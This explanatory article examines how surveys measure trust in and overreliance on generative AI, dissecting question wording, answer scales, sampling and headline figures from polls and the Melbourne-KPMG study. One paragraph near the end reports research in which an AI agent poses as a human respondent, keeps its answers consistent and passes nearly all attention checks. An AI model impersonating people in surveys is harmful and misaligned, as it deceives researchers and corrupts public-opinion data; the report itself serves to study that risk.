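# How surveys measure trust in AI-generated content and overreliance on generative AI

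## What surveys mean by trust, reliance and overreliance

Polling firms, universities and companies run surveys to find out how much people believe what generative AI produces, how they use it and whether they check it first. Generative AI means systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that write text, make images or summarise documents on request. These systems make mistakes, including fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025 and found that 63% used generative AI at least rarely, for work or in private life, and that 70% thought it made mistakes at least sometimes.

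Much of the interest in such surveys comes from worry about overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Questionnaires collect only self-reports of people's attitudes and behavior. Whether these can reveal overreliance depends on what the researchers asked, and many of the difficulties come from the word "trust".

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The vocabulary predates chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and other automation. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglecting or underusing automation, and traced it most often to false alarms. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned,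 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk on someone, or as the resulting state of risk. Lee and See separated these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude, while reliance, the actual use of what the machine provides, is a behaviour.

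People don't always rely on a machine they trust. An operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Lee and See therefore conclude that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system despite having little trust in it.

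When researchers use "trust" to mean both trust and reliance, their findings can seem to conflict. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a paper on explainable AI, compares two experiments on whether explaining an algorithm's decisions raises trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan measured trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction about whether a hotel review was genuine, and found that explanations increased it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire, in an experiment on university admissions, and found no effect. Both results can be right, because Lai and Tan measured reliance while Cheng and colleagues measured trust. The paper also cites a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on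 all of them.

### When reliance becomes overreliance

Reliance on its own is neither good nor bad. Whether it is a mistake depends on the output, which gives four cases.

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that ten scored reliance in this way. Another ten used a finer method that also considers what people decided before they saw the AI's advice, since someone who accepts a right answer may already have had that answer.

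Suppose a woman accepts all 100 answers a chatbot gives her. She has overrelied ten times if 90 of the answers are right, and forty times if 60 are right. In both cases she behaves the same way, and she would truthfully give the same reply to a survey question about how often she uses the chatbot's answers unchanged. Survey questions about behavior alone therefore can't measure the rate of overreliance, because someone has to know which answers were wrong. Asking people directly how often they accept wrong answers hardly helps, because people who noticed an error would seldom accept the answer.

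For some tasks, nobody can draw up the table. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, observe that a student writing an essay goes back and forth with the chatbot over a long stretch, with no single recommendation to accept or reject and no answer key. The worry there is less that students accept errors than that they miss out on learning when they hand over the thinking. Dependence means feeling unable to do without AI or losing control over its use, and a person can overrely on a chatbot without being dependent on it.

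### The trust ladder

Some questionnaires squeeze belief and conduct into one question. A trust ladder is a single question whose options run from full trust without review, through partial checking, to no trust. A simple invented version shows the construction:

- I trust the output and use it without review.
- I trust most of it and check the important parts.
- I have little trust in it and check everything.
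- I do not trust it.

The first option combines the belief that the output is accurate with a habit of not reviewing it. An accountant who thinks the output is accurate but reviews it because her firm requires it can agree with only half of that. The second option combines a milder belief with selective checking, and each respondent has to decide what is important. The third combines doubt with checking, so it doesn't fit a student who doubts what the chatbot wrote but pastes it in anyway. The last option doesn't describe any behavior, so both that student and a person who never uses AI could choose it.

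The options are ordered as if people check AI more when they trust it less. People who trust AI but still check it, or who distrust it but use it without checking, have to pick an option that misstates either their trust or their checking.

A survey question about trust can also measure reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, asked participants for their "level of trust on GenAI tools" and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The two lowest options, "Not at all" and "Minimal", concern only trust. "Moderate" limits that trust to certain situations ("I trust these tools in some situations"), and "Quite a bit" adds a judgement that the tools are reliable. Only "A lot" describes behaviour: "I have high trust in these tools and confidently rely on their outputs." The difference between 4 and 5 is therefore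 partly a difference between attitude and behaviour, but the scoring treats it as one more unit of trust.

*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) also combined trust and checking in a single rating. The researchers showed 63 people CoSLR, an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, and asked to what extent they trusted "the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two people (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 (30.2%) chose 1 or 2. The researchers took low ratings to mean that people would verify the output and high ratings to mean that they would accept it unchecked. But a rating of 2 could also come from someone who would ignore the summaries or use them with misgivings. No participant had completed a full literature review with the system, so the ratings reflect expectations after brief exposure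 to it.

Researchers can also define levels of trust after interviews, by sorting the answers. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), the "moderate trust" group was seven participants (38.9%) who would take AI results as a reference but wanted to verify them first. A third of the participants were in the "high trust" group. One of them also expressed uncertainty about using AI output in professional or research work, which suggests that the level of trust depended on the task.

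People who fit none of the options are easy to find. According to TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code*, a survey by the software company Sonar found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, while only 48% always checked it before committing it to a project. If the same developers answered both questions, at least 48% of them neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it, though some of them may have had only mild reservations. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026), from the Politecnico di Milano, found clearer distrust, with 71% of respondents using generative AI daily or weekly for their studies and 65% saying they did not trust its outputs. In the same study, 85% said they systematically modified the output to suit their needs, but students can do that without checking whether it is true.

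### One answer, two kinds of conduct

Even people who find an option that suits them may mean different things by it. For example, two people might both choose "I trust these tools in some situations". One plans weekend walks with a chatbot and looks up about one answer in twenty, picked at random. The other is a pharmacist who drafts dosage notes with it and looks up every figure. If each receives 100 answers in a month, ten of them wrong, and looking an answer up always exposes an error, the walker will usually accept nine or ten wrong answers and the pharmacist none. Yet both are in the same survey category. The walker's approach may still be reasonable, because a wrong opening time for a café does little harm and looking up all 100 answers would take an evening.

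People sometimes check AI answers for reasons other than doubting them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, 38% of participants said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when it seemed illogical. Only the last reason is a doubt about the answer itself. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,000 US users of AI, also found selective checking, which varied with context. Raees and Papangelis note a similar pattern in experiments, where people are less likely to overrely when a right answer matters more to them, as with an email to a boss compared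 with judging the mood of a tweet.

A better question names a specific task and asks only what the respondent would do. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) asked participants, for each of ten stages of a data analysis, whether they would "use the result without double-checking it" if an AI agent had done that stage. Answers ran from 1 (never without checking) to 5 (always without checking), and separate questions covered trust. The answers are still self-reports about an imagined case, but a low score can no longer mean only that the respondent dislikes AI.

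### Terms for reading the results

An item is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. A scale is a set of items whose answers researchers combine into one score, usually a sum or an average. The twelve statements about trust in automation that the spatial biologists rated are a scale.

The base of a percentage is the group it is calculated over, and it can change what a result means. Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026), in *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, asked 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 about trust and checking in two separate items. On trust, 39.4% answered "not at all" and 13.7% "not really", a total of 53.1%. On verifying AI answers, 47.5% chose "never" and 12.4% "rarely", a total of 59.9%. The two totals add up to 113%, so if the same pupils answered both items, at least 13% must have combined distrust with little or no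 checking. A ladder that runs from trust to reliance to overreliance leaves out this combination.

But 26.5% of the pupils never used generative AI for any of the purposes listed, and the published tables do not separate them from the users. If all these non-users ticked "never" because they had nothing to check, the share of actual users who never check falls from 47.5% to about 29%, and the 13% could consist entirely of non-users. The difference between boys and girls is harder to explain this way. Boys reported more trust than girls (30.9% against 18.9% trusted the answers at least somewhat), but a smaller share of boys never checked (40.7% against 53.2%). If trust, reliance and overreliance were steps on a ladder, the more trusting group should check less. The difference remains when non-users are removed on the same assumption, with about 22% of boys and 34% of girls never checking.

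Reliability is the consistency of a scale's scores, across its items or over time. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when answers to the items are more closely related; many researchers look for at least .70. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and obtained an alpha of .90 for two items on satisfaction, but .68 for four items on checking, rewording, correcting and approving what a chatbot does. Answers to those four items were only loosely related, and Pyae mostly analysed them one by one.

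Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. A reliable score is not necessarily valid. For example, ten near-identical statements about liking chatbots would give very consistent scores but would be a poor measure of whether people check chatbots' answers. Evidence for validity can come from the content of the items, from interviews about how respondents understood them, or from how scores relate to other measures. If a score is meant to measure behaviour, the most direct comparison is with a behavioural measure, which records what people did, such as the links they opened or the advice they accepted.

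The result of such a comparison is usually a correlation, written r. It ranges from −1, where one measure falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises, to +1, where both rise together in a perfectly straight line. A value of 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation, r², is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. In Pyae's survey, trust and satisfaction correlated at r = .50, so each accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other (r² = .25). This does not show that either causes the other.

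Pyae's data also allow a test of the ladder's main assumption. Respondents rated "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". If distrust drove checking, the correlation between the two ratings (r) should be clearly negative. It was .01, with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, from −.15 to +.17. Even at the ends of that range, trust would account for no more than 3% of the variation in checking. When Pyae left out five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating items, r moved to −.12, with an interval from −.28 to +.04, so a weak tendency for the distrustful to check more remains possible. Single-item measures are also noisy, which pulls correlations towards zero. The respondents were mostly students and were recruited from technology-minded online communities. Their checking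 was self-reported, not observed.

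## Trust in AI answers in national opinion polls

National polls on trust in AI are hard to compare. In American polls from 2025 and 2026, the share of people with little or no trust in information from AI ranges from about a third to about three quarters. Much of this spread arises because pollsters used different wording and answer options, questioned different groups, and added up the answers in different ways.

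### Four questions to the same people

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) shows how much the choice of question alone can affect a poll's results. In July and August 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,036 adults about AI in several ways.

| What AP-NORC asked | Two most favourable answers | Middle answer | Two least favourable answers |
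|---|---|---|---|
| How much people trust chatbots for information about the government | 7% (a great deal, quite a bit) | 22% (a moderate amount) | 71% (only a little, not at all) |
| How much they trust AI-powered search results to be accurate about the outcome of the midterm elections | 15% (a great deal, quite a bit) | 26% (a moderate amount) | 58% (only a little, not at all) |
| How confident they are that information from AI is "reliable and factual" | 9% (extremely, very) | 41% (somewhat) | 49% (not very, not at all) |
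| How often the results of AI chat programs are based on facts | 16% (always, often) | 43% (sometimes) | 41% (rarely, never) |

The unfavourable share ranges from 41% to 71% across the questions, even among the same respondents. Their answers can be consistent, since someone who thinks chatbots are "sometimes" factual has good reason to put little trust in them.

Trust also depends on the topic. When AP-NORC asked Americans about sources of information about the government, they were wary of most of them. Only 11% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies, and 20% in national newspapers. Chatbots still came last of the 15 sources. But AP-NORC told people to rate each source regardless of how often they used it, and 51% said they never got information about the government from a chatbot, so many of them were probably judging chatbots by reputation.

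### Accuracy, helpfulness and the share of time

Some pollsters ask how much of the time people can trust AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March 2026. Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026) draws on an April 2025 survey of 1,000 adults.

Other pollsters ask only about health information. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports a survey that the polling company Gallup ran with its partner West Health in late 2025. The question wording is in West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked users of health chatbots how accurate the information was in October 2025 (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026, *Where Do Americans Get Health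 Information, and What Do They Trust?*) and how helpful it was in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Poll | Question | Who answered | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | How much of the time people can "trust the information generated by AI" | All adults | Almost all of the time 3%, most 18%, only some 49%, hardly ever 27% |
| Verasight, April 2025 | How much of the time they can trust AI "to provide correct information" | All adults | Always 2.6%, just about always 6.4%, most of the time 28.6%, some 50.8%, none 11.6% |
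| West Health-Gallup, October to December 2025 | How much they "trust or distrust the accuracy" of AI's health information and advice | People who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | Trust 33%, neither 33%, distrust 34% |
| Pasquini and colleagues, October 2025 | How accurate chatbots' health information is | People who get health information from chatbots at least rarely | Extremely or very 18%, somewhat 58%, not too or not at all 23% |
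| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How helpful chatbots' health information is | People who use chatbots for health | Extremely or very 46%, somewhat 48%, not too or not at all 5% |

When a poll asks how much of the time people can trust AI answers, people who think the AI is equally accurate can still respond differently. Suppose two people both think a chatbot gets seven answers in ten right. One says she can trust it most of the time, while the other says "only some of the time" because he can't tell which three answers are wrong.

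The answer options also affect the result. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) surveyed Americans in the same month as Verasight. In Quinnipiac's poll, 22% said they could trust AI most or almost all of the time, while nearly 38% of Verasight's respondents chose one of the three most favourable answers. In both polls, 51% chose "some of the time", which Quinnipiac worded as "only some". The lowest option drew 24% in Quinnipiac's poll, where it was "hardly ever", and fewer than 12% in Verasight's, where it was the harsher "none of the time". The milder wording may have drawn more people to Quinnipiac's lowest option. The polls also reached people in different ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the options alone.

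Two Quinnipiac computer scientists interpreted nearly identical poll results in opposite ways. In 2025, Brian O'Neill found it "reassuring" that most Americans had limited trust in AI. A year later, Chetan Jaiswal called the contradiction between use and trust "striking", since 51% used AI to research topics but only 21% trusted it at least most of the time. People can consistently use AI without trusting it much if they check the answers that matter to them, though surveys suggest that many don't check consistently.

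A third of recent users in the West Health-Gallup poll chose the neutral option, "neither trust nor distrust". Quinnipiac offered no neutral option, so respondents had to choose a side or decline to answer. Some people choose a neutral answer because they have no opinion. Others may trust a chatbot about vitamins but distrust it about drug doses, and choose the middle as an average. The results don't show how many respondents had each reason.

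Pew's questions show that people can value information without thinking it very accurate. Among users, 46% found chatbots' health information extremely or very helpful, but eight months earlier only 18% of users called it extremely or very accurate. The two groups of users differed somewhat, and opinion may have shifted in between. Still, a patient could find a chatbot helpful for preparing questions for a doctor, even if some of what it wrote was wrong.

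### Who answers, and what they are judging

Readers can mistake a percentage of AI users for a percentage of the public. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 59% of adults never got health information from chatbots, so only about 41% rated its accuracy. Of those, 18% called it highly accurate, or roughly 7% of all adults.

Chatbot users are also self-selected. Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of frequent users thought chatbots' health information was highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who used it sometimes or rarely. Good experiences may lead people to use a chatbot more, and people who think it unreliable may stop using it. A poll of users can therefore show rising trust simply because people with doubts are no longer users.

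For its main AI survey of 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 adults but did not ask all of them whether they trusted chatbots' answers. It presented the statement "I don't trust them to give accurate information" only to people who didn't use chatbots, as a possible reason for not using them. Of these non-users, 45% called it a major reason and 30% a minor one. Those two groups together make up about 38% of all adults, a figure that excludes chatbot users who distrust the answers.

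Pew asked the users how confident they were in their own ability to use chatbots, and 37% were extremely or very confident. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes a similar question from the health research organisation KFF. Among people who used AI for health information at least monthly, 56% were confident that they could tell true information from false. AP-NORC, by contrast, asked about confidence in the information itself. Someone who is confident of spotting errors may have little confidence in the chatbot, or may rely on it more because they expect to catch its mistakes.

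A question about errors has a different weakness, because it can only measure the errors that respondents notice. In August 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people who got news from chatbots how often they came across news there that they thought was inaccurate. They could answer from "extremely often" to "never", or say they were not sure. Someone who believed every false story would truthfully answer "never", and so would someone who had seen only accurate ones. According to Pew's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 75% of adults never got news this way, so the question went to about a quarter of the sample.

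Trust in AI companies is different from trust in AI answers. In Pew's 2026 survey, 59% had not too much or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) summarises as about six in ten being "not confident". ABC News reports a CNN poll in which 69% trusted AI companies a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or profits. Pew found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, but someone with that worry can still believe a chatbot's answer to a factual question. Questions about AI in general, such as the one behind a widely quoted global trust figure of 46%, leave respondents to decide which systems and risks to consider.

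### How grouping the answers changes the headline

Pollsters rarely put four or five percentages in a headline. They add some of them together, and the result depends on where they draw the line. Suppose 100 people say how much they trust AI's answers:

| Completely | Mostly | Partly | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 37 | 17 | 8 |

A pollster can correctly report that 92% of respondents don't fully trust AI, by counting every answer below "completely", or that 25% have little or no trust in it, by counting only the answers below "partly". It would be wrong to call the 92% distrustful, because they include the 30% of respondents who mostly trust AI.

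In April 2026, Talker Research treated a lack of full trust in AI as distrust when it reported on an online poll of 1,200 American adults for the web publishing company WordPress VIP. Its article first reports that over eight in ten Americans "don't fully trust" what AI tells them, then describes 86% as "distrustful". For 42%, according to the article, the distrust arises specifically when an answer doesn't show clearly where it came from. Many careful readers would also want a newspaper to make its sources clear. WordPress VIP has a commercial interest in the result, and in the same article its chief executive recommends companies' own websites as the place to earn trust.

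In the West Health-Gallup poll, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI's health information, a figure Raynes and Maese put among their highlights. The other 96% did not strongly trust it, but only 34% of recent users distrusted it. Saying that 96% distrusted it would nearly triple the share who actually did.

The cutoff for counting respondents as confident can also make a trend look large or small. In AP-NORC (2026), the share of adults who were extremely or very confident in information from AI rose from 5% in 2024 to 9% in 2026, while the share who were at least somewhat confident rose from 35% to 50%. Most of the increase was among the "somewhat confident", so a headline about strong confidence would have left most of it out. AP-NORC told journalists that about half of adults (49%) were not very or not at all confident, but it could equally have reported that half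 were at least somewhat confident.

In the same press release, AP-NORC used two different cutoffs for trust in the federal government. It reported that 44% trusted information from federal agencies "at least a moderate amount", but for inflation it gave only the 18% who had a great deal or quite a bit of trust. The share who trusted chatbots for information about the government was 29% under the looser cutoff and 7% under the stricter one.

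The press release also described trust as use, saying that "use of AI-powered search results" had increased from 7% to 15%. In the full results, these figures are the shares of respondents who trusted such search results a great deal or quite a bit to be accurate about the outcome of the elections. The growth in trust is itself uncertain, because in 2024 AP-NORC asked about "an AI chatbot" instead. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) provides a better comparison because the question and answer options were the same in both years. The share answering "hardly ever" rose from 24% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, a change small enough to be due to chance.

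### Trust in a named author

Researchers can also ask people to compare AI with human authors. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research* (Edwards, 2026) reports a March 2024 survey of 1,010 patients in the United States and six European countries. The patients rated how much they trusted documents about clinical trials, such as a summary of results for the public, depending on who had written them.

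| Who wrote the document | A lot of trust | Some | A little | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, without human review | 12.3% | 31.1% | 32.7% | 24.0% |
| AI, with human review | 33.4% | 41.3% | 19.4% | 5.9% |
| Humans, without AI | 39.1% | 46.5% | 10.7% | 3.7% |

Human review closed most of the gap in trust between AI and human authors. The share of respondents with "a lot" of trust was 27 percentage points lower for AI alone than for human authors, but only 6 points lower when a human had reviewed the AI's work. When respondents with "some" trust are included, the gaps are 42 and 11 points.

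The documents were hypothetical and the patients read none, so they could only go by what they believed about AI, human writers and the organisations behind the trials. Among patients with a lot of trust in drug companies and academic institutions, 26.1% had a lot of trust in documents by AI alone, compared with 3.3% of those with little or no trust in such institutions. Each patient rated all three kinds of document, which made it hard to overlook whether a human was involved.

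Their answers to a more general question were very different. About two thirds (66.9%) agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images". Yet 56.6% had little or no trust in documents produced by AI alone, so at least 23% of the patients must have held both views. Part of the explanation may be the statement's wording, which Edwards acknowledges combined accuracy and appropriateness in a single item. People also tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, especially when they have no strong opinion.

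The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* found that 12% of people across six countries were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by humans. Comfort is broader than trust, since a reader may think an AI-written football report is accurate and still dislike the idea of newspapers without reporters.

Trust in a specific text can differ from trust in AI answers generally, because the reader can notice a source, a muddled sentence or a figure that seems too high. To isolate the effect of naming the author, researchers could give everyone the same summary, tell a random half that AI wrote it and tell the rest that a medical writer did. If 60% of one group and 75% of the other trusted it, the label would account for the 15-point difference. To measure how much people trust AI's writing when they don't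 know who wrote it, researchers would instead leave out the label and compare trust in AI and human summaries. Neither experiment would measure overreliance unless some of the summaries contained errors.

### Who fills in the survey

All these percentages depend on who took part. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of being chosen. For its May 2026 poll, KFF (2026) reached 1,977 adults through a random sample of home addresses and another 503 through random telephone numbers. Quinnipiac also dials random numbers, while AP-NORC surveys people from a standing panel whose members were originally selected at random.

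In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually for a small payment. Edwards's patients had signed up to a health panel and received $10 each. Verasight mixes random and opt-in recruitment, finding some members through random addresses and text messages and others through online advertising. Pollsters can weight an opt-in sample to match the population in age or education, but this doesn't help if the volunteers differ in some other way. This is an obvious risk for questions about AI, because people who enjoy filling in online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than other people are.

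A poll's published margin of error covers only sampling error, the difference that arises by chance between the people sampled and the whole population. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, it is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. AP-NORC reports 4.1 points for its poll of 1,036 adults, about the same as for a simple random sample of 570, because weighting and sample design usually reduce precision. The margin doesn't account for errors caused by misleading questions or by respondents who don't read the questions.

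Careless respondents distort the results for rare answers most. Suppose 3% of people sincerely believe they can trust AI almost all of the time, and 5% of those taking the survey click at random among four options. The measured share for that answer will be about 4.1%, more than a third too high. An answer that 49% sincerely hold will come out at 47.8%, a much smaller relative error. In 2022 Pew asked people in an opt-in survey whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes. When an opt-in poll finds a small group of AI enthusiasts, some of them may therefore be people who weren't paying attention.

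Researchers try to catch such people with attention checks, like an instruction to choose a particular answer. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that these checks offer little protection against AI. For a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, he built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person with a given age, education and background. It remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. If agents like this answered a poll about trust in AI, the poll would count AI output as public opinion.

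Westwood urged researchers to reconsider their use of online surveys that almost anyone can join. Edwards blocked repeat entries from the same internet address, but someone running many AI agents could give each one a different address. Probability panels are harder to fill with AI agents because people can't sign themselves up. Panel members could still have an AI agent answer for them, and 1,017 of AP-NORC's 1,036 respondents answered online. Quinnipiac's interviewers speak to each person by telephone, which makes it harder for an AI agent to answer instead.

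## The Melbourne–KPMG global study of trust and unchecked use

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, is the source of the widely quoted finding that 46% of people worldwide are willing to trust AI. Dynata, a company that runs online survey panels, supplied the respondents. The researchers also asked employees how they used AI at work, and 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

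### Who took part and what they judged

Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed the survey, with 1,001 to 1,098 people in each country. With a few exceptions, the samples resembled each country's adult population in age, gender and region, but they often differed from it in education. In India, 87% of respondents had a university degree, as did 76% in China. When Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, the main differences between countries remained. The samples in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than those countries' populations, and the adjustment did not account for this.

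Professional translators translated the questionnaire into each country's main languages, and other translators translated it back into English so that the team could compare the two English versions. This procedure, called back-translation, can reveal changes in meaning, but it can't guarantee that people in Japan and Brazil have the same frequency in mind when they choose "rarely".

For the questions about AI in society, each respondent judged one of four uses of AI, chosen at random:

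- generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request
- healthcare AI, which helps doctors diagnose and treat patients
- human resources AI, which helps managers decide whom to hire or promote
- AI systems in general

Respondents read a short description of how AI systems are used before answering. Employees and students then answered further questions about AI in their own work or studies.

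The team had run a similar survey in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In those countries, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by 2024. The team surveyed different people each time, so the results show how the average changed but not which people changed their minds. The comparison also leaves out generative AI, which the 2022 survey didn't cover.

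KPMG and the University of Melbourne paid for the study, and the university team states that it conducted and reported the research independently. KPMG sells advice on introducing and governing AI, so evidence of careless use by employees suits its business. Gillespie and colleagues publish the wording of the questions on conduct at work. Their charts merge some answer options, but readers can still work out which answers the headline figures on conduct include.

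### How the researchers scored willingness to trust

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, based on positive expectations of how it will work. They measured it with seven items, including how willing people were to "rely on information or content provided by an AI system", to share information about themselves with the system, and simply to trust it. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing.

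On the combined measure, 46% were willing to trust AI, 19% were neither willing nor unwilling, and 35% were unwilling. The 46% includes people who were only "somewhat willing". The University of Melbourne said in its press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, that more than half of people were "unwilling to trust AI", which is true only if the neutral 19% count as unwilling.

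People can score low without doubting the accuracy of AI answers. Someone who relies on a chatbot's recipes but refuses to give it personal details could score in the middle. People can also believe a system is accurate but be unwilling to depend on it. Of those surveyed, 65% agreed that AI could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52% thought it safe and ethically sound.

The figure is also an average across different kinds of AI. More people were willing to trust healthcare AI (52%) than AI in general (45%), generative AI (44%) or human resources AI (42%). For chatbots and similar tools, 44% is therefore the better figure to quote.

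The study surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, so Estonia counts as much as India in the 46% figure, which is therefore not the share of the world's population willing to trust AI. Willingness to trust averaged 57% in the 17 countries with emerging economies and 39% in the advanced economies, and ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria. Because most people live in emerging economies, weighting the countries by population would raise the global figure.

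### What counts as relying without evaluating

The questions on conduct at work began "At your work, how often have you…" and offered the answers never, rarely, sometimes, often and very often. They did not specify a time period, so an employee could count something that happened once, two years earlier.

| What employees had done | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | Share highlighted in the employee section |
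|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating the information | 34% | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Made mistakes in their work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% | 56% |
| Felt they could not complete their work without AI | 34% | 23% | 43% | 43% ("two in five") |
| Relied on AI for a task instead of learning to do it | 28% | 23% | 49% | 49% ("half") |

Both the 66% and the 56% include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had relied on output without evaluating it and 31% had made mistakes. Gillespie and colleagues left out "rarely" answers for the two items on needing AI, but included them when comparing employees with students. As a result, the same publication gives the share of employees who had felt unable to work without AI as 43% in one place and 66% in another.

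The base is less certain because the chart doesn't state it, but the text introduces the results as those of "employees who use AI", and the numbers support that reading. Of all employees, 27% never intentionally used AI at work, which leaves 73% who did. On another item in the same set, 72% admitted putting less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. If the base were all employees, practically every user would have had to admit this. If the base is AI users, as seems more plausible, the 66% corresponds to about 48% of all employees, and the 42% who did it at least sometimes to about 31%.

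Employees also answered a separate set of five questions about how often they engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its accuracy before using the output or considering a tool's limitations. On average, 48% said they did these things most of the time or always, and no more than 7% answered "never" for any of the five. Many people must therefore have evaluated AI on some occasions and relied on it without doing so on others.

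Employees with AI training were more likely than untrained colleagues to report careless or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), but also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% compared with 40%). Frequent AI users have many chances to do both.

Gillespie and colleagues also examined whether trust goes with less critical engagement. Their statistical model compared employees with similar AI literacy, experience of AI's benefits and harms, and employer rules on AI. Among such employees, trust one standard deviation higher went with critical engagement about a quarter of a standard deviation lower (B = −.24). Pyae found practically no correlation between trust and double-checking, but the two findings are compatible. People who trust AI at work also tend to know more about it, and AI literacy was the model's strongest predictor of critical engagement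 (B = .41). In a simple correlation, the higher engagement that goes with literacy could cancel out the lower engagement that goes with trust.

### From "have relied" to "don't fact-check"

The 66% figure counts employees who had relied on AI output without evaluating it at least once, but later descriptions presented this as a habit. Employees had reported how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". In their summary, Gillespie and colleagues wrote that two in three "report relying" on AI output in this way. The Rwandan newspaper The New Times, in *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, printed "Many rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)". Anna Desmarais's article for the broadcaster Euronews, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*, opened by saying that most employees regularly use AI but "admit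 they don't fact-check its results".

An employee who forwarded one AI summary unread but checked every other AI answer that year would truthfully choose "rarely" and be counted in the 66%, though it would be wrong to say she doesn't fact-check.

The change from "the information" to "accuracy" also matters because the original item covers more kinds of evaluation than fact-checking and more kinds of output than factual claims. An employee can evaluate a draft letter by asking whether it is polite, complete and suitable for the client, without looking up any facts. Another might rely on AI to suggest product names, which involve little to fact-check.

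### Why the mistakes may have other causes

Desmarais also wrote that 56% had made mistakes "due to their use of AI without subsequent fact-checking". This combines two separate survey items. Employees reported how often they had made mistakes due to AI, but they were not asked whether they had checked the output that led to those mistakes.

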